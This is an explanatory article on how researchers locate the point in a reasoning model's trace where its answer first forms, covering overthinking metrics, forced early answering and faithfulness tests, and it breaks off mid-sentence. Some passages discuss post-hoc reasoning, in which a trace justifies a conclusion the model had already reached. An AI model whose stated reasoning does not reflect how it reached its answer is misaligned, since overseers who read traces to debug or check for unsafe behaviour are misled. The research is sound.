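# Where the Final Answer First Appears in a Reasoning Model's Trace

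## Reasoning traces and the question of when the answer is reached

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it replies. Given an equation to solve, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and perhaps starts again before writing its reply to the user. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, thinking, or a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 popularized the design in 2024, and most leading AI companies now sell models of this kind.

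Researchers measure a trace's length in tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model produces tokens one at a time and computes each from all the text before it, so the whole trace is part of the input when it writes its reply. The boundary between trace and reply is also text. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes one tag to open its reasoning and another to close it, then writes its reply.

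### How training lengthened the traces

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how such traces arise, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with an ordinary language model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. For each question, the model they called R1-Zero generated 16 outputs. A program gave each output two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the tags. The training method then compared the outputs with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, its advantage is

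$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

and each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Neither reward depends on what the trace contains or on how long it is.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens. Rechecks and alternative approaches became common in the traces, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became frequent. In one trace printed in the paper, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait" three times and goes back to the original equation, although it had not been trained on examples of doing this.

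A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right would produce repeated checks, because a recheck that catches an error turns a failure into a success, while one that confirms a correct answer doesn't lower the reward. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a sequence of decisions and proves that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under such a reward, which means the reward never gives the model a reason to stop.

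The theorem describes an optimum, though, and actual training has limits. DeepSeek cut off R1-Zero's outputs at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and at 65,536 tokens afterwards. A trace that hits the limit before it reaches an answer presumably receives no reward, so the limit acted as a crude penalty on length. It is also impossible to tell from a rising average length alone whether the model is searching longer for an answer or rechecking one it already has, so individual traces have to be examined.

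### Why the position of the answer matters

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, gave several models the sum in the title. The reasoning models used on average 1,953 percent more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, contained 13 successive solutions, all giving 5. The paper called this overthinking, which in this field now usually means reasoning that continues after the model has reached an answer it could have given.

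Every token a reasoning model produces takes computing time and energy, and makes the user wait. OpenAI tells developers that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem, and it bills them at the same rate as visible output. It advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the reply. Developers can't easily tell from the bill how many of those tokens were unnecessary. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes an example from researchers at ByteDance in which a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 tokens of cross-checks and reformulations that did not improve it. A developer who wants to cut such tokens needs to know whether the same checking corrects wrong answers on other problems.

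People also ask where the answer appears because they want to know what a trace is evidence of. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude models draw on their thinking to produce the final answer. If so, anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, whether to fix a bug or to look for unsafe behaviour, has good reason to read the trace. But if the model would have given the same answer after a tenth of the trace, some of the rest might be justification for a conclusion it had already reached.

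*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted reasoning traces at successive points to see what the model would answer. On average, the models generated another 760 tokens after their answer last changed. This doesn't establish the title's claim that models spend the later tokens explaining a decision they have already made, because the measurement shows only when the answer last changed, not what those tokens were doing.

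### An invented trace on a real problem

Researchers who look for the answer in a trace need questions with short answers that a program can check, and they take them from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known solutions. Four of these recur:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. Its test set has 1,319 of them, and Chen and colleagues note that a middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
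- MATH-500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, gives contestants three hours for 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, as the instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems* explain.
- GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. Most researchers use a selection from it called GPQA Diamond.

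The first two are easy for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 already scored 96.4 percent on both when Chen and colleagues tested it. This helps researchers collect many traces that end in the correct answer, but it also means that many of the measurements come from problems the models solve easily.

The first problem of the 2025 AIME I, for example, asks for the sum of all integer bases b > 9 for which 17 in base b is a divisor of 97 in base b. Google lists it in the developer documentation for its Gemini models among the hard tasks that call for the maximum amount of thinking. The solution takes a few lines by hand, and Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* gives several versions. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56. The divisors of 56 greater than 7 are 8, 14, 28 and 56, which give b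 = 1, 7, 21 and 49. Only 21 and 49 exceed 9, so the answer is 21 + 49 = 70.

The table shows an invented trace of 1,000 tokens on this problem, divided into ten steps of 100 tokens each. Researchers choose what counts as a step, and real steps are much less regular than these. Zhai and colleagues split traces at paragraph breaks and before words such as "so", "wait" and "however", which gave an average of about 22 steps per trace on MATH-500 for one model and 70 for another.

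The last column shows the model's forced answer, the reply it gives when an experimenter interrupts its reasoning. The experimenter keeps only the prefix, the part of the trace from its start to the end of the chosen step, then inserts the tag that closes the reasoning and makes the model reply at once. At step 0, the model has to answer with no trace.

| Step | Tokens so far | What the invented trace contains | Forced answer |
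|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 49 |
| 1 | 100 | Rewrites the two numerals as b + 7 and 9b + 7 | 49 |
| 2 | 200 | Finds that b + 7 must divide 56 | 70 |
| 3 | 300 | Tries b + 7 = 56, so b = 49, and confirms that 56 divides 448 | 49 |
| 4 | 400 | Notes that other divisors may work too, and lists them all | 70 |
| 5 | 500 | Subtracts 7 from 8, 14, 28 and 56 to get 1, 7, 21 and 49 | 70 |
| 6 | 600 | Drops 1 and 7 because b must exceed 9 | 70 |
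| 7 | 700 | Confirms that 28 divides 196, then adds 21 and 49 and writes 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 800 | "Wait": rereads the question and checks the condition on b | 70 |
| 9 | 900 | Solves the problem again with slightly different algebra | 70 |
| 10 | 1,000 | Restates 70 and closes the reasoning | 70 |

The benchmark's reference answer is 70, and the model gives the same answer after the full trace. Three reasonable ways of measuring when the model reached 70 give different steps. The number first appears in the text at the end of step 7. The earliest interruption that yields it comes after step 2, but the forced answer doesn't stop changing until step 4.

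### Whose traces outsiders can read

Researchers need the trace itself to find any of these points, but outsiders do not have it for the best-known commercial models. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a separate model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field by default. Developers pay for all the thinking tokens in either case. OpenAI, whose current documentation recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, also withholds the reasoning text, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens used and offers summaries on request. Google describes much the same arrangement for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

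xAI is no more open. xAI's *Model Capabilities* explains that Grok 4.7 returns its reasoning in encrypted form. Users of Grok models see only a summary of the thinking, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. DeepSeek is the exception among these companies: the models in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which belong to its V4 generation, return the chain of thought in a field of its own, next to the answer.

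Some closed companies used to show more of their models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Google made the same change to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which angered developers who had relied on the raw text to debug their applications, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse.

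A summary can't be used to locate an answer in the original trace because its length and wording are different. A number halfway through the summary may come from almost anywhere in the original. Experimenters can't use forced answers either, because that method requires giving the model a shortened copy of its own trace. Anthropic requires developers to send thinking back unchanged and ignores any text they type into an empty thinking field.

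For this reason, almost all measurements use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, read every token and stop it at any point. Even OpenAI has such a model, gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning text, as a user points out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Most researchers have instead used models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chen and colleagues chose QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 as two widely recognised models with visible thinking. Zhai and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1, along with QwQ-32B, a member of the Qwen3 family and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's output. They call all four frontier reasoning models, although R1 was already 16 months old by May 2026.

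Training can greatly change how far into a trace the answer forms, so the strongest commercial models may not behave in the same way. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B with a model whose traces end sooner after the answer forms. The answer became fixed 36 percent of the way through the median trace of Qwen3.5-9B and 56 percent of the way through that of the more concise model. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can measure where this point lies for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, respectively.

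## The first place the correct answer is written

A trace's first written correct answer is the point where the reference answer first appears in it. In the invented trace on the AIME problem, this is token 700, where the number 70 first appears, and 300 tokens follow it. Anyone with the trace and the reference answer can find this point by reading, without running the model again. Researchers report either how far into the trace it lies or what share of the tokens comes after it.

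The measure comes from Chen and colleagues' paper on the sum 2 + 3, released in December 2024 and later published at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Later researchers have mostly changed how they find the answer in the text and which traces they average over.

### Solutions and outcome efficiency

Chen and colleagues divide each response into solutions, which are parts that explicitly contain an answer. A model that works out 5, checks the sum by subtraction and gets 5 again has written two solutions. They used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to separate the solutions in each response.

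They then define outcome efficiency. For problem $i$, let $T_i$ be the total number of tokens the model produced and $\hat{T}_i$ the number it needed to first arrive at the correct answer. Let $\sigma_i$ be 1 if at least one solution in the response is correct, and 0 if none is. Over $N$ problems, outcome efficiency is

$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1\,\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1} + \sigma_2\,\frac{\hat{T}_2}{T_2} + \cdots + \sigma_N\,\frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)$$

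If a model solved every problem and stopped each time it reached the answer, its outcome efficiency would be 100 percent.

QwQ-32B-Preview's response to "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" is 901 tokens long and contains 13 solutions. The first solution gives the correct answer, 5, and takes 39 tokens, which leaves 862 tokens after it. With $\sigma = 1$, $\hat{T} = 39$ and $T = 901$, the outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3 percent.

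DeepSeek-R1's response to the same question has 936 tokens. Its first solution, which counts apples, takes 158 of them, for an outcome efficiency of about 17 percent. That is four times QwQ's score, although R1's response was longer. R1 scored better because it used more tokens to state an answer that neither model needed to work out. Padding before the answer therefore doesn't lower outcome efficiency and could even raise it.

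### Results for two reasoning models

Chen and colleagues tested both models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and ASDIV, a set of 2,305 elementary-school word problems. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92 percent of the responses that ever reached a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The first solution generally took up less than 60 percent of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7 percent of the response.

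The last column of the table divides outcome efficiency by accuracy, for a reason explained below. The other figures are from the paper.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Efficiency divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 43% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 47% |
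| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 53% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 51% |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 56% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 53% |

The paper concludes that later solutions add only marginally to accuracy. This seems right for these test sets, but "marginally" could still mean several points. QwQ solved 93 percent of MATH-500. If 8 percent of those successes depended on a second or third solution, ending every response after the first solution would have lowered accuracy by about seven points, less any points gained by keeping correct first answers that the model later changed to wrong ones.

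### How failures lower the score

A more basic flaw of outcome efficiency is that failures lower the average, just as wasted tokens do. A problem the model fails to solve has $\sigma = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $N$.

The conventional models in the paper show this most clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct writes one solution and stops, so it wastes no tokens on later solutions. Its outcome efficiency on AIME 2024 is still only 23.3 percent, because it solves only 23.3 percent of the problems. QwQ scores 38.4 percent on AIME 2024 and 41.9 percent on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that QwQ wastes slightly more of its tokens on AIME.

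We can separate the two effects by dividing outcome efficiency by $p$, the share of problems with $\sigma = 1$. Outcome efficiency equals $p$ multiplied by the average of $\hat{T}/T$ over those problems, so the division gives the average position of the answer in the responses that contain it. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for $p$. For QwQ on MATH-500, dividing an outcome efficiency of 52.3 percent by an accuracy of 93.0 percent gives about 56 percent, so on average 44 percent of the response comes after the answer. The same division gives 82 percent on AIME 2024, where QwQ's accuracy was 46.7 percent, and 43 percent on ASDIV.

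The result is only approximate, since $\sigma$ is also 1 when a model writes the correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one, so $p$ can be higher than accuracy and the true position can be somewhat earlier than the quotient. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the underthinking score, a separate measure for responses that end with a wrong answer. The score is higher the earlier the first correct intermediate thought appears in the response, and it is zero if there is no correct thought.

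*THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) applies the idea to 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and has the same flaw. It uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the first correct answer in each response and sets $\hat{T}$ to 0 when there is none. Efficiency ranged from 37 to 62 percent across the eleven models tested.

The benchmark's ranking partly reflects accuracy. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, had both the lowest score, 37.1 percent, and the lowest accuracy, 62.9 percent. Dividing each model's score by its accuracy raises the smallest model's score to 59 percent and moves it from last place to fifth. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most accurate of the eleven models, is then last at about 49 percent.

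The same problem affects the token counts. Li and colleagues report that the small model wrote an average of 2,466 tokens after its first correct answer. But the reported tokens before and after that answer add up exactly to the total, so the average apparently includes every token of the failed responses, which have $\hat{T} = 0$ and contain no correct answer.

### Whether later solutions try new methods

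One might object that later solutions have value even when the first is correct. A student who solves a problem in two ways understands it better, and agreement between independent methods is good evidence that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues answered this objection with a second measure, process efficiency:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i}{T_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of tokens in solutions whose strategy had not yet appeared in the same response. GPT-4o sorted each response's solutions into groups by strategy. The definition leaves out $\sigma$, so a solution with a new strategy counts even if it is wrong.

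GPT-4o sorted QwQ's 13 solutions to 2 + 3 into seven groups. Solutions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12 each introduced a new strategy. Together they contain 323 of the 901 tokens, so process efficiency is 35.8 percent. Solution 4 repeated the counting analogy from solution 3, and solution 5 broke the sum into smaller steps, as solution 2 had.

Process efficiency was between 62 and 71 percent for the two reasoning models across the three test sets. The models often used the second solution to recheck the first by the same method, and more often tried a different method in the third. New strategies became less common again from the fourth solution on.

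These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the text after the first correct answer was new. On MATH-500, about 71 percent of QwQ's tokens belonged to solutions with a new strategy. About 56 percent of all its tokens came before or at the first correct answer, and nearly all of those must count as new because the first solution always does. That leaves about 15 points of new material in the remaining 44 percent, so roughly a third of the later text used a new strategy and the rest repeated an earlier one.

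This partly answers the objection, but a new method isn't necessarily useful. The seven strategies for 2 + 3 include converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considering modular arithmetic. Repeating a calculation by the same method can catch an arithmetic error, but process efficiency counts it as waste. The measure is better evidence of how varied the later solutions are than of whether the model needed them.

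### Counting steps instead of tokens

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) uses a simpler ratio. It splits a response into steps at each new line and finds the first step that contains the correct answer. If that is step $k$ of $n$, the ratio of the first correct step (RFCS) is $k/n$. The paper computes RFCS only for correct responses, so failures don't lower the average. A low RFCS means that much of the response comes after the answer first appears, and an RFCS of 1 means that the answer first appears in the last step.

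They tested three models on MATH-500: a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, a further-trained version of that model called DeepScaleR, and Qwen3-8B. In all three, more than half of the correct responses had an RFCS below 1. Neither the further training nor the stronger model improved this substantially. The earlier example of a model that wrote 452 tokens after the answer comes from this paper.

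Counting responses with an RFCS below 1 is a weak test of waste, because the count includes both a response that restates its answer once in the last line and one that spends 50 paragraphs on rechecks. The average RFCS is more informative, but it still measures lines, so a one-line equation counts as much as a long paragraph. If a model derives the answer in long paragraphs and checks it in short lines, RFCS will overstate the share of the text that comes after the answer. Huang and colleagues found that the average rose markedly after they trained models on shorter reasoning paths, so it does reflect at least one change that it should.

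### Rules for finding the answer

All of these ratios require a way to locate the answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, do this without a second model. After the model finishes, they split its reasoning at the words "Wait" and "But" or at blank lines, and take the earliest chunk that contains its final answer. Multiple-choice questions are harder because a trace can argue for an option without naming its letter, so for these they also accept summary words and reflection words as indirect signs that the model has decided.

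They look for the final answer rather than the reference answer, so their rule also works on traces that end with a wrong answer. This matters on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions that the 14-billion-parameter model they studied answered correctly only 27 percent of the time. There the first answer came after an average of 4,922 of 6,321 tokens, so 22 percent of the text followed it. On AIME 2024 it came after 5,023 of 10,796 tokens, and 53 percent of the text followed it. Some of that later text followed a wrong answer, so these shares aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

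A judge model can recognise answers that no simple rule would match. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether one model's trace helps another model solve the same problem, so they needed to know when the trace reveals the answer. They cut each trace into ten roughly equal segments and had a DeepSeek model find the earliest one that states the complete correct answer. They told it not to solve the problem, infer an answer from hints or combine fragments from separate steps. If a statement crossed a boundary, they counted the later segment.

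The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 50 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but the judge chose among only ten segments, which is much easier than finding the exact token. A perfect record on 50 cases also can't rule out an error rate of around 5 percent.

ZebraLogic is a problem for any such rule because each answer is a whole grid of facts. The first correct answer appears only when the trace states the complete grid, which may be long after the model has worked out most of it.

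For AIME, Cheng and colleagues searched for the reference answer as a standalone number. Luo and Chen (2026) did the same in *DoubtLess* when they tested a method for shortening traces. On multiple-choice questions, they looked for the correct letter in a phrase such as "the answer is B". They did not split traces for problems whose answer is a mathematical expression, because the same answer can be written in many ways.

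They applied this rule to Qwen3-32B, which attempted each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems three times. The 65 correct traces averaged 7,624 tokens before the answer and 3,553 after it, so 32 percent of the tokens came after the answer. The paper gives a range of 32 to 69 percent across benchmarks.

Luo and Chen calculate these percentages by averaging the token counts first, which gives long traces more weight. Chen and colleagues instead calculate a fraction for each problem and then average the fractions. Suppose one trace has 700 of its 1,000 tokens after the answer and another has 2,000 of 10,000. The mean of the two shares is 45 percent, but only about 25 percent of all the tokens come after an answer. The 45 percent figure describes a typical trace, and the 25 percent figure is closer to what a developer who pays by the token would save.

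### Chance matches and tentative answers

The correct number can appear in a trace for unrelated reasons. In the invented trace, step 3 contains 49, one of the two bases. If the reference answer had been 49, a search for it would have stopped there, four steps before the model finished the problem. AIME 2025 answers such as 16, 19 and 49 can easily turn up in a calculation, but others, such as 821 and 907, are much less likely to.

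Dang and colleagues print in full a DeepSeek-R1 trace that contains a real case. The model is asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". It numbers the letters from 1 to 10, and the first standalone 3 in the trace is the label of the third letter, where the model has counted only one R. It doesn't reach a count of three until the ninth letter. Treating the label as the answer would place the answer too early by a few dozen tokens at most. A rule that splits the trace at "Wait" would put both numbers in the same chunk, so coarse chunks can hide small mistakes of this kind.

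Right after the list, the model writes "that would make it three Rs?" but then writes that it thought the word had two. This could count as a first answer because the number is correct and comes from a proper count, but the model hasn't yet stated it as a conclusion. A researcher studying when the result first became available would probably include it, while someone designing a rule for stopping the model might wait for a firmer statement.

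Luo and Chen checked their automatic rule against human judgement. Two annotators independently marked the first statement of the correct answer in 39 correct traces from 16 AIME problems. They accepted tentative statements and equivalent expressions but excluded numbers that appeared incidentally.

The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with the rule, or with each other, on the exact position, but it does report another result using their marks in place of the automatic ones. For that result, a small model reads each trace twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to be thorough, and the two instructions lead to different predictions of the next token. The difference was 7.4 times as large after the answer as before it with automatic matching, and 7.1 and 7.4 times as large with the two annotators' marks. Under all three sets of marks, 84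 percent of the total difference came after the answer.

The figures are so close that the automatic rule probably wasn't badly wrong on most of the 39 traces. It could still have been wrong on some of them, because early and late errors could cancel out. The check also covered only traces of at most 12,000 tokens, and a number is more likely to appear by chance in a longer trace.

Chance matches always make the share of tokens after the answer too large, because they place the answer too early. Missed answers make it too small. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model first writes "one half", a strict search will miss it and stop at a later restatement. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, Luo and Chen could locate the answer only where it was an integer. In the 21 correct traces they could use, 85 percent of the tokens came after the match, far more than on their other benchmarks.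 Chance matches on small integers may explain some of this, but with so few traces, a handful of very long rechecks could also have raised the figure.

### One problem, two traces

All the rules give the same result on the invented trace. With $\hat{T} = 700$ and $T = 1{,}000$, 30 percent of the tokens come after the answer. The steps are equal in length, so RFCS is also 7/10. A judge that reads ten segments would choose the seventh, and splitting at "Wait" would end the first chunk at the same place, because step 8 begins with that word. The rules agree because the trace is tidy and 70 never appears by chance.

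Luo and Chen print a real trace by Qwen3-32B on the same problem, with very different proportions. It has 3,414 tokens, of which 2,369, or 69 percent, come after the model first states that the sum is 70. In those tokens the model lists the divisors of 56 again and confirms by division that both bases work. It rederives the condition on b + 7 by a slightly different route, then rejects each of the smaller divisors again. It restates 70 several times, and none of the checks changes the answer.

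## The first point at which a forced answer is correct

A model may be able to give the correct answer several steps before writing it down, as in the invented AIME trace. Researchers look for the earliest point at which it can do so by forcing answers from longer and longer prefixes of the trace.

### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

The procedure that Zhai and colleagues used is typical:

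1. Let the model finish, save the trace, and keep it only if the final answer is correct.
2. Divide the trace into steps.
3. Give the model the problem and the first k steps, then the marker that ends its reasoning and the words "The final answer is", followed by an open box for the answer.
4. Let the model write at most 64 tokens, always taking the most probable next token, and read the forced answer from the box.
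5. Compare the forced answer with the reference answer, then repeat with a longer prefix.

The model reads shortened copies of one saved trace instead of reasoning again for each cut, so the forced answers differ only because the prefixes do. Testing every step would require one forced answer per step, so Zhai and colleagues tested only about 30 evenly spaced cuts on traces of more than 30 steps. This spacing can place the first correct answer too late by up to about 3 percent of the trace.

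The answer cue and the token limit are necessary because the end marker doesn't reliably stop a model from reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker partway through the traces of four models and let the models write full replies. With one method of choosing the cut, QwQ-32B later produced a second end marker in an average of 34 percent of its responses. The text between the two markers looked like ordinary reasoning. In eight AIME responses by a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained "wait" a median of 22 times.

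This was more likely after early cuts. On MATH-500, the distilled model produced a second marker about 40 percent of the time when the cut removed at least 90 percent of its reasoning. Without a cue and a limit, an experimenter could therefore credit the first step of a trace with an answer that the model worked out after the cut.

In the main tests of *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) closed the reasoning on a multiple-choice question and compared the probabilities the model gave to each option's letter as the next token, instead of having it generate an answer. On finished traces, the most probable letter matched the model's own answer 98.3 to 100 percent of the time. Forcing an answer therefore distorts little at the end of a trace. Distortion is harder to check in the middle, because an unfinished trace has no natural answer for comparison.

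### The early-answering test

The procedure predates reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) called it early answering. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer. They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is inevitable. If the reasoning is post-hoc, removing its end shouldn't change the answer.

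Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful assistant, not as a reasoning model. They told it to think step by step about questions from eight multiple-choice sets, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences. They then asked for the single most likely answer with the reasoning cut off after each sentence, and also with all of it removed. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

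On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time and raised its score from 28 to 43 percent. On three sets of school science questions, reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. The model hardly needed to reason about the easiest set, where it scored 96 percent with or without a chain of thought.

Changing the answer after reasoning did not always improve accuracy. Answers on LogiQA, which has logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, depended on the reasoning more than those on any other set except AQuA, but accuracy improved by only one point. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without the reasoning.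 Today's models are much more capable than either of these.

Lanham and colleagues were studying explanations rather than wasted tokens, so they compared each forced answer with the model's final answer, right or wrong. They also reported the agreement at every cut instead of looking for the first success, which meant that a lucky guess at one cut had little effect on their results.

Later tests of faithfulness use other scores. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) compares only the answer without reasoning and the answer after all of it, and scores the reasoning 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The paper warns that a request for "only the answer" may itself change how the model processes the question. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much less probable an answer $a$ to question $q$ becomes when the experimenter removes step $i$ and everything after it from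 a trace $r$:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

This score can detect a change that doesn't alter the forced answer. If the later steps raise the probability of the answer from 40 to 95 percent, the forced answer may stay the same, but the score is well above zero.

### The critical point and the redundancy ratio

Zhai and colleagues use the reference answer and look for the first success. Let $F(k)$ be the forced answer after step $k$ of a correct trace with $N$ steps, and let $a^\star$ be the reference answer. They define the critical point $k^\star$ and the redundancy ratio $\rho$ as

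$$k^\star = \min\{k \in \{1, \ldots, N\} : F(k) = a^\star\}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

The critical point is the first correct forced answer, and ρ is the share of the steps that come after it.

In the invented trace, the forced answer is 49 after step 1 and 70, the correct answer, after step 2, so $k^\star = 2$. The trace has ten steps, so $\rho = 1 - 2/10$, which means 80 percent of the trace comes after this point, compared with 30 percent after the correct answer is first written.

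The trace also shows a weakness in the definition. After step 3, where the model confirms that 49 is a valid base, the forced answer goes back to 49. Zhai and colleagues describe everything beyond the critical point as redundant for the model itself, but this holds here only if the model stops right after step 2, because once it has written step 3, it needs step 4 to recover.

They do distinguish between a step that the model no longer needs to reach the answer and a step that it generated in vain. The ratio measures only whether the model still needs the step, so it counts a check of a correct answer as redundant even when there was good reason to check.

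### Results for four models

Zhai and colleagues took 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Four models each attempted every problem three times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in a correct answer, and the table covers only these.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct traces | Average steps | Median k* | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 163 | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% |
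| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 347 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 172 | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 332 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 120 | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 261 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 171 | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 314 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% |

The average redundancy ratio ranges from 61 to 93 percent. In six of the eight rows the median critical point is one step, so the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces. The averages are higher on MATH-500, at 7.2 steps for QwQ-32B and 9.1 for Qwen3, because some traces needed many more steps. Counting words instead of steps changes the ratios by less than five percentage points.

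A model can have a higher ratio without being able to answer earlier. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-7B needed an average of 1.5 steps and DeepSeek-R1 needed 2.7, but DeepSeek-R1 has the higher ratio because its traces are more than twice as long. Since k starts at 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 − 1/N. On GSM8K, this limit averages about 82 percent for R1-Distill-7B and about 94 percent for Qwen3. Much of the difference between models on GSM8K therefore comes from the length of their traces.

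Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the way they divide a trace affects the result. They normally merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the step before it. With thresholds of 6, 12, 18 and 24 words, the ratio for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 stayed between 75.7 and 76.3 percent. The threshold matters little, but the main table gives 69.0 percent for the same model and benchmark, which should match the 12-word result. Zhai and colleagues don't explain the seven-point gap. Their confidence interval of about two points either side of 69.0 percent is probably too narrow.

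Individual DeepSeek-R1 traces vary widely. On a number-theory problem about converting between bases, the model needed all 45 steps, so the ratio was zero. Another problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. The first step shows that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0. The model then wrote 85 more steps, repeatedly deriving the same result and discussing which base the logarithm had.

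That opening step contains a solution, but the source of an early correct answer isn't always so clear. On a problem about seating people in a circle, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 141 steps, and its forced answer was again correct after the first, which only set up the count. The model might have finished the calculation without writing it down, guessed the answer, or remembered it, since MATH has been public since 2021.

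### One success among many attempts

The main objection to the critical point is that it takes the first success from a series of attempts, so lucky guesses count. Suppose a question has four options and a model guesses at random, independently, after each of ten prefixes. The probability that at least one guess is correct is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

These lucky guesses would also come early. Imagine a model that guesses in this way after each of the first nine steps and gets the answer only from the tenth. Its average critical point would be

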